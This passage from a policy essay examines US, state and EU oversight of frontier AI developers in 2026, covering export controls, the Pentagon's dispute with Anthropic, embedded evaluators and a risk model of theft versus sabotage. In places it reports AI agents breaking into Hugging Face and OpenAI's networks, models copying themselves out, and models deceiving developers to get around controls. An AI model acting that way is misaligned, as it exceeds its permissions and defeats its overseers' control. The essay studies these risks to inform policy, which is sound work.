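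Sacks got much of what he wanted. Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the window to 30 days and keeping the scheme voluntary. The order still rules out licensing, and NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes him praising it for that reason.

Within a month the administration had nevertheless restricted two companies' newest models. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of customers vetted by the government (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The delay was probably short, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in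 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had in effect created compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress, whose politics are very different, reached a similar conclusion in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Sacks was therefore largely right about where voluntary testing might lead, but if he thought that stopping the order would keep officials out, he was wrong. Kahn reports that the White House blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies in the spring, before there was any order to sign. The White House paid less attention to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although tests had found it almost as capable. Ball called government access on case-by-case terms "opaque and essentially lawless", and Frazier and Rozenshtein feared that a serious attack would then lead to hasty and excessive rules.

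Sacks has since proposed using product liability to discipline AI companies, without any system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability leaves officials less room to favour one company over another, because a court decides each case after hearing both sides. But it does little about harm that victims cannot trace or that no company could pay for.

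### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence that officials may abuse security powers is the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency.

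When the talks failed, the government did far more than buy from somebody else. internetcases' *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic* lists the three actions that Anthropic challenged:

- President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to its commercial relationships connected with the military.
- The Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a possible route for sabotage.

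On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked these actions. She found evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising its position in public (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). In its own records, the Pentagon gave the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. Lin called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for constitutionally protected speech. She also noted that the Pentagon had praised Anthropic as a partner and vetted it thoroughly before the dispute became public (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026).

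The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems. The remaining restrictions cover the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

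Each side can find support in these rulings. An army has a legitimate interest in not depending on a supplier that may object to a mission, but it could have acted on that interest by ending the contract. The wider measures are harder to explain unless officials wanted to punish the company. They also had little to do with the reasons for security oversight discussed so far, because the dispute was over who should decide how the military uses Claude, not over theft or loss of control. The episode is therefore little help in judging whether inspection works, but it is strong evidence that officials can invoke security to pressure a company.

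The government was trying to remove limits on what it could do with AI, including limits on surveillance of its own citizens. Officials who oversee developers might seek the same thing by offering quick approval in return for fewer restrictions on government use. Such a bargain should especially worry anyone who fears that a president could use AI to carry out a coup.

### Two models taken offline

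Anthropic's next conflict with the government did concern the danger of its models. On 12 June it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with the administration's export controls, having released Fable 5 to the public only that week. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

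Chen (2026) adds in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not easily establish every user's nationality in an afternoon, so Americans lost access too.

Anthropic said that the directive did not specify the security concern, and called the matter a "misunderstanding". A company that doesn't know what is wrong cannot fix the fault or show that officials have made a mistake, and the public cannot tell whether officials are responding to a real emergency or acting on a grudge. Secrecy can still be reasonable when an explanation would help attackers. It was natural to suspect a grudge because one branch of the same government was already in court against Anthropic, but nobody has shown that a grudge lay behind the order, and the restriction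 on OpenAI's model two weeks later is slight evidence against it.

Even so, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Limits on officials

Critics of state power are right that a hostile administration could misuse an AI law. But the lack of one did not protect Anthropic in 2026, when officials acted against it using existing export controls and procurement powers. The June directive had much the same effect as mandatory licensing, although Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose licensing without a basis in statute.

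A law written for frontier models could restrain officials in ways that these older powers do not. Congress could require officials to apply a published test to every developer above the same threshold and to give written reasons, in secret to a judge if necessary. Emergency orders could expire after a few weeks unless a court renewed them. Frazier and Rozenshtein also look to Congress for stability, because companies cannot plan around policy that depends on the president's latest telephone call. A lack of public support may not be the obstacle to such a law. In a poll of Republican voters reported by Kahn, 87% wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security, though the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned the poll.

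Courts offer real protection, but they are slow. Lin acted within weeks of the Pentagon's designation, but the appeals court did not rule until September, and the June order took effect the day it was issued. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. Congress therefore has reason to set deadlines and standards of evidence in advance, since judges can enforce a clear rule more confidently than a general duty to be reasonable.

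It would also help if the people who inspect a model were not buying from its developer. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, its opponent in a negotiation and the judge of whether it was a security risk. Civilian inspectors with no contracts to award would have less to gain from an unfavourable finding, and a company could share information with them without weakening its bargaining position.

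These protections work less well against informal pressure. A company that agrees to a private request, as OpenAI did in June, has no order to challenge in court, and it may not want to offend officials who will review its next model. A law could require officials to record such requests and report them to Congress within a fixed time. Legislators could then see whether officials were treating one developer worse than its rivals.

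## Whether theft and sabotage change the case for oversight

Limits on officials matter most when a government wants to make a company act against its wishes. Officials who only helped companies keep out spies would need fewer powers, and companies would have less reason to fear abuse. The case for oversight is therefore easier to make if it rests only on theft and sabotage, since nobody has to accuse a developer's leaders of anything. Whether that case is enough depends on how much of the danger comes from thieves and how much from the developer's own copy of the model.

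### Two copies of one model

A simple formula helps to compare the two. Let *d* be the chance that the developer's own copy causes a catastrophe, whether because a customer misuses it, because it escapes control or because an executive abuses it. Let *q* be the chance that somebody steals the model, and *s* the chance that a stolen copy then causes a catastrophe. The total risk is

R = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − qs)

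Here (1 − d) is the chance that the developer's copy causes no catastrophe, and (1 − qs) is the chance that theft leads to none. Multiplying them assumes that a catastrophe with one copy doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe with the other. The figures in the table are invented, with q = 0.3 and s = 0.1 throughout.

| Risk from the developer's copy (d) | Total risk (R) | Saved by halving q | Saved by halving d |
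|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.015 | Nothing |
| 0.02 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 0.10 | 0.127 | 0.014 | 0.049 |

When d is zero, the developer's own copy is perfectly safe, but there is still a 3% chance of catastrophe from a stolen one. Most of the harm would fall on other people, so the developer will probably spend too little on preventing it. A government therefore has reason to check the developer's security, or help pay for it, even if it trusts the developer completely.

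If d is 0.10, preventing all theft would still leave a 10% risk, which is most of the danger. Guards and isolated networks don't stop a company from giving its agents too much access or releasing a model too early, so protection against theft cannot replace oversight of the developer's conduct.

Halving d reduces the risk more than halving q whenever d is larger than qs, which is 3% in this example. Two officials can therefore agree about the threat from spies and still disagree about what to do first, because one puts the risk from the developer's own copy above 3% and the other does not. Christiano's 10% estimate for an AI takeover next year covers the whole industry, but anyone who accepts it would probably put d above 3% for at least one developer.

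The difficulty of reducing each risk matters as well as its size. Engineers know many ways to make theft harder, but nobody yet has a reliable way to halve the chance that a very capable model escapes control. An official might sensibly start with security even if d were the larger number, as long as work on d did not wait until security was finished.

### What the thief leaves behind

The single figure for s averages over very different thieves. Suppose that an intelligence service has a 25% chance of stealing the model and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, while for a criminal group the figures are 5% and 35%. If at most one of them succeeds, q is still 0.3 and the risk from theft is still 3%, but criminals account for only a sixth of the likely thefts and more than half of the risk. An intelligence service would have its own reasons to guard a stolen model, since its government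 does not want terrorists to have it either, though the 5% would be too low if the state meant to use the model in a war. If the figures are roughly right, protection that stops criminals but not leading states, such as RAND's SL3, is worth more than the number of thefts it would prevent suggests.

A stolen copy may also be more dangerous than the original because the developer's precautions don't come with it. A developer that is unsure of its model can have a second model watch it, limit its access to other systems and require a human to approve risky actions. These precautions lower d, but they do nothing about a stolen copy unless the thief sets up similar ones. A thief that wants to stay in control has a motive to do so, but may not know which precautions the model needed and may be in a hurry. The more a developer relies on precautions around the model rather than on the model itself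 being safe, the more important it is to prevent theft.

The independence assumption fails if training has given the model a dangerous flaw, because both copies then have it. The two disasters may overlap, which would make the total risk lower than the formula gives. With d at 0.02, it could be as low as 0.03 instead of 0.049. Repairing the flaw before a theft makes both copies safer. Halving d and s together would cut the total from 0.049 to 0.025, while halving d alone would cut it only to 0.040. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can reduce the risk from both copies, whereas a filter on the developer's servers helps only with the developer's copy.

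### Sabotage and the developer's own copy

Sabotage does its damage through the model that the developer keeps using, so it raises d in the formula. Suppose that d would be 2% without tampering, that there is a 5% chance that somebody has corrupted the model without anyone noticing, and that a corrupted model has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. Tampering then raises d to almost 4%, which is above the 3% at which working on d becomes more valuable than working on theft. An inspection that caught half of the tampering would bring d back to about 3%.

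An inspector looking for sabotage does not need to know who the saboteur is, because a foreign spy, a bribed engineer and a chief executive would all have to change the training data, the training code or the weights. So an official who fully trusts a company's leaders still has a reason to want outsiders to examine its models, and the same examination might expose those leaders if the trust turned out to be misplaced. The biggest change that sabotage makes to the case for oversight is this reason to inspect the models themselves, since theft alone is a reason to inspect only networks and buildings. A company can also agree to have its models inspected without conceding that its executives need watching.

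However, Lamerton and Roger's experiment showed that inspectors have to do more than question the model. The company can safely choose which records they see and receive the findings first if the suspect is a foreign spy, but if it might be the chief executive, the inspectors have to choose the records themselves and report to somebody outside the company.

An inspection for tampering would also miss some faults that matter. A company could release an untampered model before finishing the safety tests, or drop a promise to pause, without any sabotage. Officials who worry about such decisions need to examine how the company makes them, and the threat of sabotage is not a particular reason to do so.

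### Theft, caution and the race to be first

The formula treats d and q as separate, but a developer's fear of theft may affect how carefully it works. People in AI safety make two arguments about this, with opposite conclusions.

One argument is that theft removes the leader's margin for caution. A developer seven months ahead of its foreign rivals could spend three months on extra safety tests and still be ahead. If a rival can steal the model as soon as it is finished, those three months may put the leader behind. The problem is worst with a model that can do AI research, because the thief can use it to develop the next one. If this argument is right, better security would reduce d as well as q.

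The other argument is that secure weights raise the stakes of the race. If nobody can steal the winning model, the winner may keep its advantage for years, whereas a leak would soon let the loser catch up easily. Each side therefore has more to gain by winning and more to fear from losing. Both may cut corners to finish first, in which case better security would increase d.

Either effect could be larger than the direct benefit of preventing theft. If d is 0.02, halving q reduces the total risk from 0.049 to 0.035. If the more secure lead also allowed the developer to halve d, the total would fall to 0.025. If a fiercer race doubled d instead, the total would rise to 0.054, above the original 0.049.

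The argument about racing seems weaker at present because private companies do most of the racing. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other for customers, investors and researchers, and a copy held secretly by a foreign intelligence service hardly changes what either company gains by winning. The argument would be much stronger if governments ran the leading projects and saw them as a way to gain lasting military dominance.

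But the argument about caution has a similar weakness. Good security protects the American lead over China, but an American developer's closest rival is usually another American developer. If Anthropic spent three extra months on safety, it would lose ground to OpenAI however well it guarded its weights. The country may therefore have several months to spare that no single company can use without falling behind the others. A rule or agreement covering all the leading American developers would let them use some of that time.

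Theft strengthens the case for overseeing how developers behave as well as how they secure their models. A rule that slowed developers down might let a thief take the lead if their models were badly protected. Without such a rule, companies with strong security may use the lead it protects to go faster.

### Eight measures and what they assume

Some measures assume only that a company has enemies, while others assume that the company might do wrong or give a misleading account of itself.

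| Measure | Main threats it addresses | Does it assume distrust of the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | Theft, and a model copying itself to outside machines | No |
| Warnings from intelligence agencies | Theft and sabotage by foreign states | No |
| Staff vetting | Theft and sabotage by employees | Only of individual employees |
| Checks on training data | Sabotage by outsiders or insiders | No, unless the leaders are suspects |
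| Tests before release | Misuse by outside users | Only if officials doubt the company's own tests |
| Audits of the company | Carelessness, loss of control and tampering | Partly, since auditors check the company's account |
| Whistleblower protection | Misconduct that leaders conceal | Yes |
| Power to halt training or release | Dangers from the developer's own copy | Usually, since a willing company needs no order |

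Distrust in this sense does not require suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. Companies have outsiders audit their accounts even when nobody suspects fraud, because investors cannot check the figures themselves. Similarly, an executive who would gladly stop training if rivals had to stop too might welcome a government power to halt it.

An order to halt binds only the developer, so it can't stop a thief who already has the model. It can prevent a theft only if officials issue it before the developer has anything worth stealing.

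Tests before release, though popular with governments, also miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs. A tester who receives only the finished model cannot see those procedures.

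Some of the measures conflict with each other. Vetting can weaken whistleblower protection, because an employee whose job depends on a security clearance may fear losing it after reporting a superior. A law could prevent this by letting an independent body hear appeals. The most serious conflict is between keeping a model secure and letting enough people study it.

### What strict security costs safety research

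Safety researchers have few general theories, so they rely largely on experiments with the most capable model they can get. They train it in different ways to see how its behaviour changes, or search for weaknesses in the system that monitors it. Wide access speeds up this research, but every extra person or AI agent with access gives a thief another possible way to steal the model.

Under strict security, researchers may have to wait for approval before running an experiment or installing a tool. Limits on outgoing data particularly hinder interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because its results can be large and may reveal something about the weights. Researchers also hear less about other teams' work. They may be unable to use the newest model as an assistant because nobody yet knows whether to trust it, which becomes a serious disadvantage once models do research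 as well as people.

The strictest measures can create new weaknesses. RAND's SL5 calls for tight limits on outside software suppliers, and a company might respond by writing its own versions of common tools. The new tools would lack the years of use that have given people time to find flaws in popular public ones. The company would also need more engineers, any of whom might be disloyal. AI that finds software flaws should reduce the risk from untested tools, though probably not immediately.

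With the invented figures, halving q is no longer worthwhile if the delay to safety research raises d from 0.02 to more than about 0.035. That would be a large increase, but it could happen at a company that relied on its own researchers to find problems before release. But strict security also slows work on making models more capable, which gives safety researchers more time. Whether d rises or falls then depends on whether rivals slow down too. A company that adopts the strictest measures alone loses time to its rivals, so a standard shared by all the leading developers would harm safety research less than one company acting alone.

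Researchers do not need an isolated building to study a model whose weights anyone can download. For the newest models, a government that paid for secure facilities could make room in them for safety researchers, including some from outside the AI company. The government would have to start well before the danger was obvious, because a company probably needs years to build such a facility and get its staff used to working there.

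### METR at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, two companies began letting outsiders examine their models without giving them copies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic wants to account publicly for its decisions, but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It is therefore letting evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about the risk.

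Anthropic gave a team of six METR employees equipment and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that it cannot veto publication. This is an improvement on the earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, which the company could have blocked.

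Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the limits of the arrangement. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was confidential and might help rivals move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

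*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland to a British parliamentary committee, summarises findings striking enough to make outsiders want the evidence. Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agrees.

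Readers have to rely on METR and Anthropic itself to judge these estimates, because only those two organisations have seen the evidence. Their agreement is some reason to believe the estimates, since Anthropic had little to gain by confirming a finding that would alarm legislators. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers who might have interpreted it differently cannot see it.

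Writing in a personal capacity in September, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. An auditor can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of loss of control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. Secrecy therefore does more harm here than in a mature field, because researchers need to argue over the evidence to develop the rules.

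### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI followed with agreements for four organisations to examine the alignment of its models and the systems that monitor them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the organisations as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

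*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, details the terms of a six-week project, starting in early December, on how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the staff and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report.

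The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public knows least about these models, and one of them was among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The full findings will go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. This is useful if OpenAI's managers have missed a problem, but it is a weaker safeguard if the board shares the managers' commercial interests.

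Apollo Research has more time and a wider remit. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six to spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them, during training and internal use as well as in tests. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

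That rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it weakens the assessment as a check on misconduct. An employee who knows that a manager ignored a warning may be the only source, and OpenAI can decline to confirm the story. The public would then learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. An assessor therefore can't replace a whistleblower who has a legal right to report misconduct to somebody outside the company.

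Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but he thought it fell short of Altman's promise. He was least impressed by the role of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, because it looked to him like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. This may improve safety more than another public report would, but it is not independent scrutiny.

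Money is less of a concern with two of the others. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Both still need the companies' permission to return. An assessor that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, and a government inspector with a right of entry would not have that reason.

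Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. An assessor with excellent access might discover a serious fault, and the company might carry on anyway. Neither theft nor sabotage would explain that outcome, and only someone with power over the company's conduct could change it.

### Sharing secrets with a legislature

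The dispute over METR's report shows how the risk of theft can be used to argue against scrutiny. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text. White refused on 4 December, accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and calling this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee examining the risks to the country.

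Anthropic's worry about rivals is reasonable. RAND treats research techniques as secrets worth protecting from spies, and restricting access to them makes little sense if a report then publishes them. But Byrne is right that this supports confidentiality, and evidence can stay confidential even if outsiders other than the company's chosen evaluators see it. The redacted material is also probably the best available evidence of how close AI is to speeding up its own development, which is a question of public policy.

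The remaining objection is that a committee might leak or be hacked. Attackers do target outside bodies. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and systematically probed its public-facing systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. If ten bodies each held a copy of a secret and each had an independent 2% chance of losing it in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 18%.

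Outsiders can often examine evidence without taking a copy. Transluce's staff, for example, are to work at OpenAI's offices on devices that OpenAI provides. Legislators could similarly read an unredacted report in a guarded room, with an adviser who understood it, and leave without notes. They could then check whether METR's conclusions followed from its evidence without creating another copy that could be stolen.

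This kind of access becomes more important as security improves. The better a company guards its research, the less customers, journalists and independent researchers can check what it does. The public then relies more on the few outsiders the company lets in, so it matters more who chooses them and whom they report to.

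## Which agency should oversee, and with what powers

METR and the other embedded assessors work on terms that the companies offered and can decline to renew. If a government wanted to choose the inspectors itself, it would have to decide which official chooses them and what that official may order a company to do.

President Trump has relied on voluntary arrangements: Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, a testing framework in August and an accord with six companies in September. California and the European Union have binding laws. In Congress, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put the Commerce Department in charge of a national system, and a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the job to the Energy Department.

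| Measure | Main threats covered | Who runs it | Does it bind developers? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Misuse for hacking | The NSA and several departments | No | The order, but not the threshold or the framework |
| September accord | Misuse and loss of control | The companies, with a White House task force | No | The accord itself, two pages long |
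| California's SB 53 | Misuse, loss of control and some thefts | State emergency office and attorney general | Yes | Companies' safety frameworks and model reports |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Misuse, loss of control and theft | The European Commission's AI Office | The Act does; the Code is one way to comply | The Code and some company summaries |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Misuse, loss of control and theft | Commerce Department | It would | Frameworks, redacted audits and final emergency orders |
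| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Misuse and loss of control | Department of Energy | It would | Mainly what the department reports to Congress |

### A threshold that measures hacking

Section 3 of Trump's June order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. A developer may ask whether its model counts. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can help officials choose those partners. The section does not authorise a compulsory licence.

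A test of hacking ability is a poor guide to whether a model will stay under control. The order covers a model that hacks expertly but reliably stops when told to. It doesn't cover one that hacks badly but hides its mistakes from its supervisors, which may be the bigger worry for someone who fears loss of control. Sometimes one model has both problems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled enough that the NSA would probably have designated the models behind them. But the 30 days of access come before a planned release, and OpenAI had no plan to release one of those models.

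The order does little about model theft either. Its statement of purpose mentions protecting American intellectual property from adversaries, but it has no provision for developers to secure their model weights. Its confidentiality and insider-risk requirements apply to the access developers give the government.

Much of the rest of the order is about protecting likely targets. It directs the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. A hacking threshold suits that purpose because officials can use it to decide when to warn defenders, but it is much less suitable for deciding which models a general oversight system should cover.

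### The framework that the White House did not publish

On 4 August officials showed the framework to a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them once they are public.

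That exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. Testing an open-weight model can make a difference only before its release. The framework could not have reached Chinese developers anyway, since it is voluntary and American. But the exclusion also shuts out any American company that plans to publish the weights of a very capable model, while leaving the review open to rivals that keep their weights private.

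During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access. These restrictions come closer than any other part of the administration's voluntary scheme to addressing theft and internal deployment, but they last at most 30 days. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as near to launch as possible, by which time a company's staff and agents may have been using the model for months.

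There is a fair case for keeping the test itself secret. If it were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. There is much less reason to keep the definitions or the reviewers' identities secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". An official could apply such vague terms to one company and not another, and nobody outside could tell.

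The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, thought a licensing regime was taking shape in private. Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from larger rivals. On the day of the briefing, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it judged a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

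### The September accord and its deadlines

The accord of 29 September covers much of what the June order misses. Mascellino describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and makes sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

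These are all commitments about the developer's conduct. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, deals specifically with the theft of weights. Within four months, the administration had produced one scheme covering what outsiders might do with a model and another covering what goes on inside the company, but neither set a standard for protecting models from theft.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to handle AI policy. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names its leaders as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the civilian agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the task force has to reconcile a fiercely divided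 Cabinet.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in mid-October the task force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, task force officials met the six signatories in December and set a deadline for them to hire outside auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadline is 31 December, and that standards for the companies' controls and reviews by their boards are to follow in January.

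The companies will therefore have auditors before there are agreed standards for them to apply. An auditor can use the first weeks to learn how a company works, but in an early report it could assess little more than whether the company follows its own rules. The accord also has no penalty for missing a date. The FTC might be able to impose one, because it can already act against firms that deceive the public, and a company that falsely claimed to be keeping the accord might qualify. But the penalty would be for the false claim, so a company could avoid it by claiming less about its compliance.

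### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights. They must also send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

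This law's definition of an incident has a large gap. Unauthorised access to weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If an intelligence service quietly copied a model, nobody would be hurt at the time, so the developer would have no duty under this law to report the theft, even though an early warning would be more useful than a report after an attack.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting time to 72 hours. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whose examiners already inspect the books of powerful firms. But neither state has spies or weapons scientists, so each would have to rely on the federal government for much of what it needs to know about attackers.

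The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Its signatories set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to RAND's SL3. They report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including any escape of model weights, whether through theft or the model copying itself.

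The penalties also differ greatly. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the Act, while California can fine it $1 million per violation. Meta refused to sign the Code but still has to comply with the Act. A European regulator can also restrict a model's sale in Europe but has far less power over a training run in Texas.

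### Incidents and inspections under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and lists the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan among five original cosponsors. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the oversight system, and companies' duties would grow with their size. The amounts in the table are totals for the previous three years.

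| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report incidents; publish a report with each new model |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; report on risks from internal use every three months |
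| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Four kinds of event would count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

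Under this list, a theft or a loss of control is reportable even if nobody is hurt, unlike in California. The list also puts theft, tampering and misbehaviour by the model into a single reporting system. This is sensible because a company that finds its weights on an unknown server may not know at first whether a spy or an AI agent put them there.

The bill would give a developer 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. A company that monitors its agents badly learns the facts late and so may lawfully report late. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion and ten days after the agents had begun to attack OpenAI's own networks. The bill also does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI might have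 argued that agents it could still switch off did not qualify.

The size limits leave another gap because a company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent billions on a model, used it only for its own research and sold nothing would have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit. People worried about internal deployment would want to inspect this kind of laboratory.

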